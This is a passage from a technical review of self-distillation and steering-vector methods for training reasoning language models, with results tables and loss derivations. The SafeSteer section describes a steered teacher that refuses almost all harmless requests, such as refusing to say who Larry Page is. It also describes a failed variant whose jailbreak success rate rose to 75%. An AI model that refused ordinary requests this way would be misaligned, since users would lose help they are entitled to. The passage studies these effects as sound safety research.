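| Thinking off | Correct | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Thinking off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Thinking off | Another problem's | 64.9 | 19.1 |

Showing the teacher the correct solution made no visible difference. With thinking on, all six students gained about two points, though part of that gain may come from choosing the best saved version of each. With thinking off, only students of a thinking teacher improved, and they improved most when the teacher had no solution. These students had learned to think even with thinking off, and many wrote the marker that closes a block of thinking, although the block was already closed. A developer who wants a higher thinking-off score would do better with ordinary fine-tuning on the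 reference solutions, which raised it to 50.0.

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports the same pattern and calls it "reasoning arbitrage". After 100 steps, students whose teacher had only the problem scored higher with thinking off than students whose teacher also had the solution. The differences were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes, though the smallest could be chance.

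The solution may still add a little. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace. A Qwen3-1.7B student gained 1.8 points when its teacher had no reference, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, the full trace added 2.0 points halfway through training, but by the end the model scored below its starting point with or without it.

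### An unrelated solution in the prompt

Even when the two models use the same mode, extra text in the prompt can change the teacher's predictions, whatever the text is about. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the correct solution in the teacher's prompt with a problem and solution from another dataset, which could not help the teacher solve the original problem.

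The first column of figures below shows the forward KL between teacher and student before training, averaged over ten models. The other two show how many percentage points accuracy changed after training five of these models on attempts of at most 256 or 1,024 tokens.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Divergence before training | Change, 256 tokens | Change, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.016 | −3.7 | −5.0 |
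| Unrelated problem and solution | 0.054 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct solution | 0.108 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

The unrelated text moved the teacher half as far from the student, in KL divergence, as the correct solution did. KL divergence measures only the size of a shift, and the two texts may favour different tokens, so the result does not necessarily mean that half of OPSD's signal is irrelevant. But a student whose teacher saw the unrelated text can learn only the effect of having extra text in the prompt, and with longer attempts it lost as much accuracy as a student whose teacher saw the correct solution. Li and colleagues point out that their control changes the whole prompt, so it cannot separate the effects of the text's length and content.

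The size of the divergence also poorly predicts how useful it is for training. Showing the teacher only the final answer barely changed its predictions but did the most damage. Adding a full reasoning trace to the solution raised the divergence to 0.179, and Qwen3-1.7B then scored 30.8%, compared with 35.3% with the solution alone. Wrong answers worked about as well as right ones. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% when the teacher had the correct answer and 42.2% when it had a wrong one.

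### Learning the manner without the knowledge

A student that never receives the solution can still learn to write like a model that has it. Suppose that, given the problem and the attempt so far, several solutions s are possible. Let qₛ be the teacher's next-token distribution when it has solution s, p the student's distribution, and q̄ the average of qₛ over the possible solutions. The average forward KL then splits into two parts:

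average of KL(qₛ ‖ p) = average of KL(qₛ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

The student cannot affect the first part, so the best it can do is match the average teacher q̄, which brings the second part to zero.

Suppose that, as far as the student can tell, an answer is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits. The teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Averaged over the ten possible answers, every digit gets 0.1, so the student learns nothing about the digit. Now suppose that after a line of working, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20, while the teacher gives it 0.02 because its prompt already contains the answer. If the teacher does this whatever the answer is, the average is also 0.02, so the student's probability falls to 0.02 and it learns the teacher's confidence without learning the answer.

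In practice, the student can also learn some of the content. It may be able to work out part of a solution from the problem, and it can memorise the solutions to its training problems, though memorising them does not help with new problems.

The change in manner would be useful if the teacher made "Wait" less likely after correct steps and more likely after mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal's experiments suggest that it cannot do this reliably. With the reference solution in its prompt, the teacher solved between 41% and 64% of hard problems, compared with at most 3% without the solution. It could also often continue from a flawed attempt to a valid solution. But when they asked it whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones. Its token-by-token disagreement with the student was usually no larger on wrong attempts than on right ones. The teacher can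 apparently use the reference solution to solve the problem without identifying where the student went wrong.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" often come just before a model checks a step or tries another approach. Robert and Qader's review describes several studies in which these words became rarer. In one, Kim and colleagues found that teachers with more information expressed less uncertainty, so did their students, and the students' accuracy fell on unfamiliar kinds of problems. In another, Kaur and colleagues studied models that reason at length and measured relative accuracy losses of up to 17%, along with fewer points at which the reasoning could change direction. The same information helped models that answer directly.

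OPSD's cap does not directly prevent this, because a token that the teacher makes less likely adds a negative amount to the forward KL and so never reaches the cap.

The effect also depends on whether the teacher has thinking on. Li and colleagues found that, with thinking off, 32% of Qwen3-4B's answers contained "wait" before training. The share fell to 18% after training with a teacher that also had thinking off, and rose to 47% with a thinking teacher. In OPSD's original setup, the thinking teacher can therefore add expressions of doubt to the student's direct answers, even though having the solution in its prompt makes such expressions less likely.

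It is less certain that losing these words causes the drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher discouraged them in both direct attempts, where training helped, and long thinking attempts, where training did harm. Relaxing the loss at these words hardly changed how often the student used them. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with thinking turned on for both teacher and student, accuracy fell by 2.8 points while answers became 18% longer, so the models were not simply reasoning less.

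In the worst case, training damaged the model's ability to give an answer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 4-billion-weight model on mathematical reasoning, which brought its accuracy to 34.7%, and then applied OPSD. Accuracy fell to 2.0%, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 89% to 3%.

### Performance on new problems

SDPO's reported gains in programming have a different weakness. According to Adhinarta and colleagues, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on every problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but withheld half of each problem's test cases, then evaluated the model on the same problems with all the test cases. The evaluation included new tests but no new problems, so it doesn't show whether the model can solve problems it wasn't trained on.

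Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two halves and trained three models on one half. On the other half, SDPO lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. SDPO improved the models on the training problems, and the programs they wrote usually passed the withheld tests too. The models also learned faster with SDPO than with GRPO at first.

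They found a similar contrast in science. Training Qwen3-8B on one of four scientific subjects with SDPO raised its accuracy in that subject about as much as GRPO did, and considerably more in chemistry. But SDPO lowered average accuracy in the subjects and tool-use tasks outside the training set by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. When they trained on tool use instead, SDPO did slightly better than GRPO on the other tasks.

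To see why, they compared the direction in which each method changes the weights. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Distillation would follow it too if the teacher were ideal in a particular sense. Let π(y) be the student's probability of writing the complete answer y, and let R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The ideal teacher is

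π*(y) = π(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This teacher raises every correct answer by the same factor and does not favour any particular way of reaching it. Since ln(π / π*) equals ln Z − R / β, reducing the reverse KL to this teacher is the same as raising expected reward, apart from a constant factor. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that forward KL gives the same direction.

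They then measured how well real training gradients matched the policy gradient on new problems, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. For mathematics, all 24 OPSD variants on Qwen3 models scored between −0.21 and −0.07, while GRPO with thinking off scored between +0.02 and +0.17. For programming with Qwen3-8B, SDPO scored −0.17 and GRPO +0.12. On Olmo-3-7B, a model from another family, OPSD's values were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

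This is evidence that a teacher with the solution is far from ideal, but it does not predict the result of a whole training run, because the similarity describes only a very small first step. OPSD with a thinking teacher raised Qwen3-8B's thinking-off accuracy by at least 13.8 points, even though its first step pointed away from the policy gradient for that mode.

### Correcting the teacher's signal

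If access to an answer changes the teacher's manner in much the same way whether the answer is right or wrong, subtraction should remove the change. This is the idea behind *OGLS-SD*, by Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026). The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program sorts them into correct and incorrect. The teacher then scores the student's text with each of these attempts in its prompt in turn. Yang and colleagues average the logits over the correct attempts and the reference solution to get z⁺, and over the incorrect attempts to get z⁻. The target logits are

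z = z⁰ + λ(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z⁰ is the teacher's output without any attempt in its prompt, and λ rises to 3 during training.

Suppose the logit for "wait" is normally 2.0 and drops to 0.5 when the prompt includes any attempt, correct or incorrect. The difference between the logits with correct and incorrect attempts is zero, so the target stays at 2.0. If another token's logit is 1.5 with correct attempts and 1.0 with incorrect ones, its target rises by up to 1.5. The student learns from these targets only on its incorrect attempts. A small extra term trains it on the endings of short correct attempts, because otherwise its answers could grow too long to finish.

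Across five mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 58.1% before training, 62.1% with OPSD and 64.8% with OGLS-SD. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 74.9%, 76.3% and 78.3%. With OGLS-SD, the student also kept more of its expressions of doubt than with OPSD. On one test of 30 problems, averaging over correct attempts without subtracting the incorrect ones gave 57.1%, and the full method gave 61.7%. The difference is about 11 answers out of 240, which is some evidence that the subtraction helps, but not conclusive. OGLS-SD also loses much of OPSD's efficiency, since it needs eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens per problem.

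Purified OPSD, which Zhanming Shen and colleagues published in July 2026, corrects the target without needing failed attempts. As Qiu and Agarwal describe it, the method discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the original model predicts when given only the problem. This takes three passes through the frozen model.

Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD with thinking on for both teacher and student. In this setup, a teacher without the solution would be identical to the student at the start and would teach it nothing, so any gain must come from the solution or the text around it. After 100 steps, models trained with Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while those trained with standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, the original model scored 55.8%, the student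 trained on standard targets 52.4%, and the one trained on purified targets 58.5%. When accuracy was declining in a standard run, switching to the purified method restored it.

### The case for the method

The results for Purified OPSD are the best reply to the critics, because they show that a teacher with the solution can improve a student that uses the same mode. On this view, the problem is how OPSD builds its target, which a developer can fix. What the teacher sees also matters. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the student scored 5.3 points higher when the teacher received a corrected version of the student's own attempt, with the correct steps left unchanged, instead of a reference solution.

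Defenders can also point out that the critics often trained for longer than Zhao and colleagues recommended. In one of Qiu and Agarwal's comparisons, students whose teacher had the solution were 1.0 to 1.9 points ahead at step 20 but had fallen behind by step 100. Stopping early helps only if developers can reliably tell when to stop, and Li and colleagues found that the training loss does not show when that is.

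Another argument for OPSD is that it uses far less compute than GRPO, whatever the source of its gains. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps with each method on the same mathematics problems. OPSD raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO raised it to 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. On Qwen3-8B, however, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, while GRPO lowered it to 63.4%.

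GRPO needs answers that a program can check. Adhinarta and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation also has uses where no such check exists, but their experiments did not cover those cases.

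## Distilling a steering vector to improve reasoning

Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation (ACSD), which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, alters the teacher with a steering vector. The developer computes the vector once, from the model's own attempts at a few hundred problems, and adds it to the teacher's residual stream at every position of every answer. A teacher with a worked solution in its prompt also reacts to the extra text itself. A steering vector avoids this problem because it adds no text to the prompt.

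### Computing a steering vector

Most steering vectors are a difference of means. The developer collects texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that show the opposite, runs the model over both sets, and records the residual stream at one layer. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the general formula:

v = average activation on the wanted texts − average activation on the others

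Steering then replaces each activation x with x + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on polite answers and (1, 2) on rude ones. Subtracting the rude average from the polite one gives the vector (2, −1), and adding half of it to an activation of (4, 4) gives (5, 3.5). The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common and keeps every difference between them, including ones the developer never thought about. If the polite answers are also shorter, the vector encodes brevity along with politeness.

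### Persona vectors

The simplest way to train a steering vector into a model comes from *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights*, a December 2025 blog post by Makwana. The method starts from a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a personality trait such as sycophancy. To compute one, the developer writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The developer then has the model answer 20 questions under both kinds of prompt and takes the difference between the average activations.

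A copy of the model with the vector added at a middle layer then writes answers, and the student learns to match the copy's probabilities on those answers under forward KL. Makwana used both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another model graded the students' answers only for the trait and for coherence, so any other side effect would have gone unnoticed. Several of the published scores are runs of consecutive digits, such as 45.678 and 56.789, so they are not reliable evidence of how well the method works. Other researchers have built steered teachers to strengthen refusal.

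### From 2,048 attempts to one vector

To contrast better and worse reasoning, Lu and colleagues had the model attempt each of 512 mathematics problems four times and used a program to check the final answers. Attempts that reached the right answer within a token budget went into the positive group, and all other attempts went into the contrast group. The budget was 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most closely, and 4,096 for four other models.

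With that budget, 914 of the DeepSeek model's attempts were correct and short enough. Of the other 1,134 attempts, which formed the contrast group, 221 were incorrect and 913 were correct but too long. Because four fifths of the contrast group had the right answer, the vector mostly reflects the difference between shorter and longer reasoning.

Lu and colleagues scale each activation h to length one, so that positions with unusually large activations do not dominate, and average within each group to get μ₊ and μ₋. They then scale the difference to length one as well:

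d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The steering vector comes from only the first B tokens of each attempt. A short correct attempt keeps the lines that state the answer, but a long attempt loses its ending. The vector may therefore also capture the difference between finishing an answer and being in the middle of one.

At each position where the teacher predicts a response token, it replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

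h + α‖h‖d

With α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation it changes.

### Choosing the layer and strength

Training a student for every possible layer and strength would take too much compute, so Lu and colleagues use a test called recovery that needs less. They take one attempt from the contrast group at each of 256 new problems, cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and let the model continue it twice with up to 12,288 more tokens. Recovery is the share of these 512 continuations that reach the right answer.

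For the DeepSeek model, recovery was 26.6% without steering and 66.0% with the vector at layer 18 and α = 0.3, a setting chosen from 78. Each of the other models was tested with 20 settings. A high recovery score does not necessarily mean the vector improves reasoning. Most long attempts would have succeeded if allowed to run longer, so a vector that only made the model finish sooner would also score well.

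Still, choosing the setting by recovery worked well. Lu and colleagues trained students with six combinations of layer and strength, and the one chosen by recovery scored 71.9% on their mathematics tests. The other five scored between 68.7% and 69.9%, above the untrained model's 67.6% but below GRPO's 70.8%.

### Training the student

The student writes one answer of up to 4,096 tokens to each training problem, and the steered copy scores it. Training lasts 200 updates on 32 answers each and uses LoRA with rank 64. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss at each position is a forward KL with a cap on every vocabulary token v:

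Σᵥ min( q(v) ln(q(v) / p(v)), 0.06 )

The cap, which comes from OPSD, can make a training step move the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "so" and "but" a probability of 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. "So" contributes 0.26 to the loss, which is over the cap, so it counts as a constant 0.06 and no longer affects the gradient. "But" contributes −0.17, and the only way left to lower the loss is to make "but" even more likely.

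### Results on five models

Lu and colleagues tested the students on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, sampling 12 answers per problem. They compared ACSD with OPSD, GRPO and RLCSD, a method that adjusts GRPO's updates using teachers that have seen correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | OPSD | GRPO | RLCSD | ACSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
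| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

ACSD scored highest on all five models, but its lead over the next best method was only 0.1 to 1.6 points. Each figure comes from one training run, and Lu and colleagues chose among saved versions using the peak-score protocol of Zhao and colleagues, which inflates the scores of all trained models relative to the original. OPSD is also a weak baseline, given the results of Adhinarta and colleagues.

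However, Adhinarta and colleagues' explanation for much of OPSD's success does not apply here. The two DeepSeek models and OLMo-3-7B-Think are built to think before they answer, so their students had no separate thinking mode to learn from the teacher.

For programming, Lu and colleagues computed a new vector from attempts at Codeforces problems, trained the DeepSeek model on other Codeforces problems, and tested it on the 175 problems of LiveCodeBench v6. Training raised the share of programs that passed from 49.6% to 51.0%. It raised the share of problems solved by at least one of 12 programs from 65.7% to 70.9%, a gain of about nine problems. GRPO reached 67.4% on this second measure and OPSD 66.3%. The larger gain with 12 tries suggests that the student still writes varied programs. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, SDPO produced fewer distinct solutions to its training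 problems than GRPO did.

Training on the programming problems took 60 GPU-hours with ACSD, 62 with OPSD, 101 with GRPO and 642 with RLCSD, though GRPO and RLCSD ran for 450 updates instead of 200. Preparing the vector took another 19 GPU-hours: 11 to sample the attempts, 2 to compute vectors at five layers and 6 to sample attempts for the recovery test. This brings ACSD's total to 79, not counting the search for a layer and strength. Searching 20 settings takes 10,240 continuations, five times the number of attempts used to compute the vector, and could use up the 22 GPU-hours that ACSD saves over GRPO. Lu and colleagues suggest trying only one middle layer and three or four strengths.

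### Random, shuffled and reversed vectors

The experiments with other vectors are more convincing than the small leads in the table, which would be weak evidence by themselves. Lu and colleagues kept the layer, strength and training data the same and replaced the vector with a random one, a copy with its numbers shuffled, or its exact opposite. The student's accuracy declined during training in all three cases, but improved with the real vector. The gains therefore do not come from self-distillation in general or from disturbing the teacher by a certain amount.

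*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that students can learn random vectors, even from lists of numbers, so an inability to learn such vectors doesn't explain the random vector's failure either.

Two further vectors separate correctness from length:

- The short-versus-long vector compares the 914 short correct attempts with the 913 long correct ones. It improved the student throughout the 100 updates shown, though the full ACSD vector reached a higher peak.
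- The right-versus-wrong vector compares the 221 incorrect attempts with 221 correct ones of nearly the same length (the averages differ by 78 tokens). It helped at first, but accuracy then fell below the untrained model's.

So a difference in length alone was enough to produce a useful teacher, but a difference in correctness alone was not. The comparison slightly disadvantages the right-versus-wrong vector, which might have done better with its own layer and strength, because Lu and colleagues had tuned those settings for the full vector. The small number of attempts used to compute it probably doesn't explain its weaker result, since a vector computed with the full ACSD recipe from only 64 attempts at 16 problems still brought the student to 70.8%.

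That result comes from a series in which Lu and colleagues reduced the number of problems step by step. The cosine similarity compares each vector's direction with the original vector's.

| Problems used for the vector | Cosine similarity | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 71.9 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 70.4 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72.1 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 71.5 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 71.0 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 70.8 |

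The series also gives a rough idea of the noise. The vectors from 256 and 128 problems are about equally close to the original, but the students trained with them differ by 1.7 points, which is more than ACSD's margin over the best other method on any model. ACSD probably improves these models, since every row is at least 2.8 points above the untrained model's 67.6%, but its advantage over GRPO is uncertain.

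The vector also works across problem sets. When Lu and colleagues trained the student on hard problems from another collection, DeepMath, it reached 71.0% with a vector from those problems, 70.6% with one from easy DeepMath problems and 70.1% with the original vector. A developer could therefore compute the vector on problems that take little compute to sample and check.

### A teacher that solves fewer problems than its student

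One would expect a good teacher to be good at mathematics, but the steered model often is not. Lu and colleagues tested the original models with the vector left on while they wrote whole answers:

| Model | Layer | α | Original | Vector left on | ACSD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.30 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | 0.30 | 40.4 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
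| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 16 | 0.10 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.05 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 | 0.05 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 |

At α = 0.30 the vector destroyed most of the models' ability, and at lower strengths it made little difference. Steering never came close to the student's accuracy. Makwana's method, in which the steered copy writes the training text, would have trained the two DeepSeek students on mostly wrong answers.

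In ACSD, the teacher only predicts the next token after text that the student has written, so the teacher's mistakes cannot accumulate. Training also moves the student only part of the way towards the teacher's predictions. If it went all the way, the student would write much the same text as the steered model and score about as badly. ACSD seems to work because a small step towards this teacher helps, even though the teacher is steered far past the point where the vector helps. The gain therefore depends on the number of updates and the learning rate, and a developer who trained longer to match the teacher more closely could lose it.

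### Which words the training changes

Lu and colleagues also examined how the vector changes the training signal. They computed how one training step under ACSD and under OPSD would move the student's logits at every position in 256 answers by the DeepSeek model.

ACSD was designed partly because OPSD's signal fades in long answers. Zhao and colleagues had suggested that once the teacher has read a long stretch of the student's text, later tokens become easy to predict, which leaves little to correct. In line with this, OPSD's updates were 97% as large as ACSD's in the first 2,000 tokens, 85% in the next 2,000 and 66% beyond 16,000.

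But this can hardly explain ACSD's better results, because both methods trained on answers of at most 4,096 tokens. Their updates were of similar size in that range, and OPSD's faded only at later positions. The random vector also shows that larger updates are not necessarily better. The two methods' updates differed much more in direction than in size. Their cosine similarity was only 0.30 even in the first 2,000 tokens, and it fell to 0.11 late in the answers.

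To see which words were responsible, Lu and colleagues had a language model label each passage by its role, such as deduction, backtracking or final answer. ACSD lowered the logits of "probably", "perhaps", "but" and "however" and raised those of "wait" and "actually" where the student was expressing uncertainty. In final answers, it lowered "but" and "however" and raised "therefore" and "thus", while OPSD did the reverse.

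The cap on the loss may explain why the teacher seems to discourage "therefore" just as the student states its answer, even though the teacher has the solution in its prompt. If the teacher makes "therefore" so much more likely that the word exceeds the cap, the training step lowers its logit. The signs show what training does to the student, which may not match what the teacher predicts.

### Correctness, brevity or confidence

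The positive group's attempts are correct more often than the contrast group's, and they are shorter and probably more confident. The vector could encode any of these differences, or a mixture of them.

The right-versus-wrong vector's failure already counts against correctness. A much smaller experiment does too, and suggests that a model can carry information about its correctness that is of no use for steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 3 million weights to combine six numbers into a target number, backtracking when it reached a dead end. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the final answer would be right. Near the end of an attempt, its AUROC was about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But adding the corresponding vectors to the activations did not reliably help. In one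 comparison on 256 problems, the best settings corrected five wrong answers and made three or four right ones wrong.

There is more evidence that distilling a steering vector can shorten reasoning. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) computed a vector for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the ACSD experiments, by comparing the model's activations before and after it settled on an answer. They then trained the model's weights so that its activations at layer 18 matched the steered ones once it could already give the right answer. The trained model reasoned 20% to 24% less on five sets of problems, and its accuracy stayed within three points of the original's. On one of these sets, a random vector of the same size made the reasoning 3% longer. Leaving the halt vector on during generation lowered accuracy, much as it did with ACSD's vector.

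Stopping sooner could make a model more accurate. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that extra reasoning changed their original model's answer from right to wrong on 21% of problems, and from wrong to right on only 5%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised its accuracy from 66% to 82%. But their student model did not achieve this gain, so shorter reasoning alone may not explain the four points that ACSD added to the DeepSeek model's score.

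For confidence, the closest comparison is *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026). Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues had a model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer, and they computed a vector from the high and low ratings. Adding the vector made the model less likely to backtrack. Adding it weakly from the start of an answer shortened the reasoning of three models by 8% to 20% and lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting 5,000 tokens before adding it recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that confidence does the most harm early on.

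ACSD's effect on "probably" and "perhaps" fits the confidence explanation, but its effect on "wait" fits neither the confidence nor the brevity explanation, because a more confident or briefer model should say "wait" less often. ACSD also slightly lowered the logit of the token that ends the whole text, so the vector does not simply make the model end its text sooner, although a reasoning model ends its thinking with a different marker.

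The three explanations are hard to separate because the properties occur together in ordinary attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that the number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's answers predicted whether they were correct, with an AUROC of 0.81. After correcting for length, this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A vector that separates short attempts from long ones would therefore also capture hedging.

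The best-supported reading is that ACSD's vector mainly encodes efficient reasoning that is ready to conclude and, to a lesser extent, correctness. One could test this by comparing it directly with the halt vector, since both exist for the same model, but the comparison might not settle the question. Two vectors can have similar effects without pointing in similar directions. For example, Cheng and colleagues' confidence vector was almost perpendicular to another vector that suppressed backtracking about equally well.

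### Side effects

Lu and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics for five models and in programming for one. They did not measure the length of the students' answers, which would have been the simplest test of the brevity explanation. They also did not test whether the students still refuse harmful requests, follow instructions, or express confidence in proportion to how often they are right. They tested each student only on the kind of task it had trained on, so they would have missed losses on other tasks, such as those Adhinarta and colleagues found with SDPO.

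The change in hedging words is a reason to check accuracy, because training a model to express less doubt may harm its reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solution in view. These answers contained few expressions of doubt, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0%. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the loss of doubt may not be the only cause. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. A model of the same family was trained on its own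 reasoning with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and its accuracy on the same competition fell from 50% to 30%.

Kim and colleagues count "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" together as signs of uncertainty, while ACSD encourages the first and discourages the other two. This might be harmless, or even an improvement, if "wait" leads to a check and "perhaps" only softens a sentence. But if the student is still wrong just as often on some kinds of question and no longer signals its doubt, a user who relies on "perhaps" to spot doubtful answers would be worse off.

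## Limiting the change: refusal and watermarking

Researchers have used some altered copies as teachers even though the copies would be useless if deployed. One refuses nearly every request, including harmless ones, and another favours words with certain initial letters in everything it writes. The researchers wanted the student to refuse only harmful requests, or to favour the letters only when instructed to, so the training has to keep the rest of the teacher's behaviour out of the student.

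### A teacher that refuses everything

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made their teacher with a refusal steering vector. They computed the vector by comparing the model's activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then added it to the residual stream at one layer and every position. The steered models refused 96.5% to 100% of 805 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. When asked who Larry Page is, the steered Llama-3.2-3B said it could not give guidance on illegal activities such as hacking. The steered Qwen2.5-7B warned that cleaning a showerhead could harm the user's health.

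Li and colleagues compared a teacher using the vector with one using a system prompt, which would have been simpler. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, averaged over seven tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.59% originally, 4.46% with a prompt that told the model never to produce harmful content, and zero with the vector. However, they did not train a student on the prompted teacher, and their two-sentence prompt was probably a weak one. Fu and colleagues trained with three prompts. The weakest, a single sentence, turned 9% to 19% of answers from unsafe to safe. The strongest, which also ruled out educational versions and partial help, turned 54% to 78% of them safe.

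### Finding the safety tokens

SafeSteer trains the student on only 50 entries of the vocabulary, which Li and colleagues call safety tokens. To find them, they have the steered copy write eight answers to each of 160 harmless instructions and keep the first few tokens of each answer (seven for Qwen models, five for Llama models). At each position, they compare the steered copy's probability q for every vocabulary token v with the probability o that the original model gives it after the same text:

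Δ(v) = ln( q(v) / o(v) )

At each position, the 200 tokens with the largest Δ get one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes overall become the safety tokens. The instructions are harmless, probably because the original model would often refuse harmful ones too, leaving little difference to measure.

Voting keeps very rare tokens from dominating the list. Suppose steering raises the probability of "sorry" from 0.003 to 0.3 at some position, and that of a stray word fragment from one in ten billion to one in a million. Δ is 4.6 for "sorry" and 9.2 for the fragment, although neither model is likely to write the fragment. With voting, each gets one vote at this position, and only tokens that rank high at many positions make the list.

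The list also depends on how many positions of each answer are used. With only the first, it consisted of openings such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With the first seven, words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful" moved to the top, because by then the steered copy had begun to explain its refusal.

One variant, in which the original Llama-3-8B rather than the steered copy wrote the answers used for the selection, failed badly. The list filled up with line breaks and other formatting tokens. The student learned to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and its attack success rate on JailbreakBench, one of the seven tests, rose from 1% to 75%. Li and colleagues' explanation is that this model's first few tokens determine whether it refuses, so steering no longer brings out refusal words once the text has started as a normal answer. A developer could have caught the fault before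 training by reading the 50 tokens.

### A loss over 50 tokens

For training, the student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. The steered copy scores them, and the loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence with all but the safety tokens S left out:

Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over v in S

Here p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. The training set contains no harmless requests. One pass through it in batches of four requests takes about 25 updates.

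Because the loss covers only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, whose probabilities don't add up to one, it is no longer a true KL divergence, and its minimum is no longer where the student matches the teacher. In general, the minimum is where the student gives each safety token 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. For example, if "Sorry" is the only safety token and the teacher gives it 0.9, the loss is −0.05 when the student gives it 0.01, falls to its minimum of −0.33 at 0.33, and rises back to zero at 0.9. The loss as written therefore raises the chance of a refusal where the student would hardly ever refuse, but doesn't make the student as extreme as the teacher. Where the student already refuses as firmly as the teacher, the loss slightly lowers the chance of a refusal.

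### Results on four models

The table gives the attack success rate, the average score on five tests of general ability, and the share of the 805 AlpacaEval requests that the model refused. All figures are percentages, and the first number in each cell is the original model's.

| Model | Attack success | General ability | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2 → 4.0 |
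| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6 → 1.2 |

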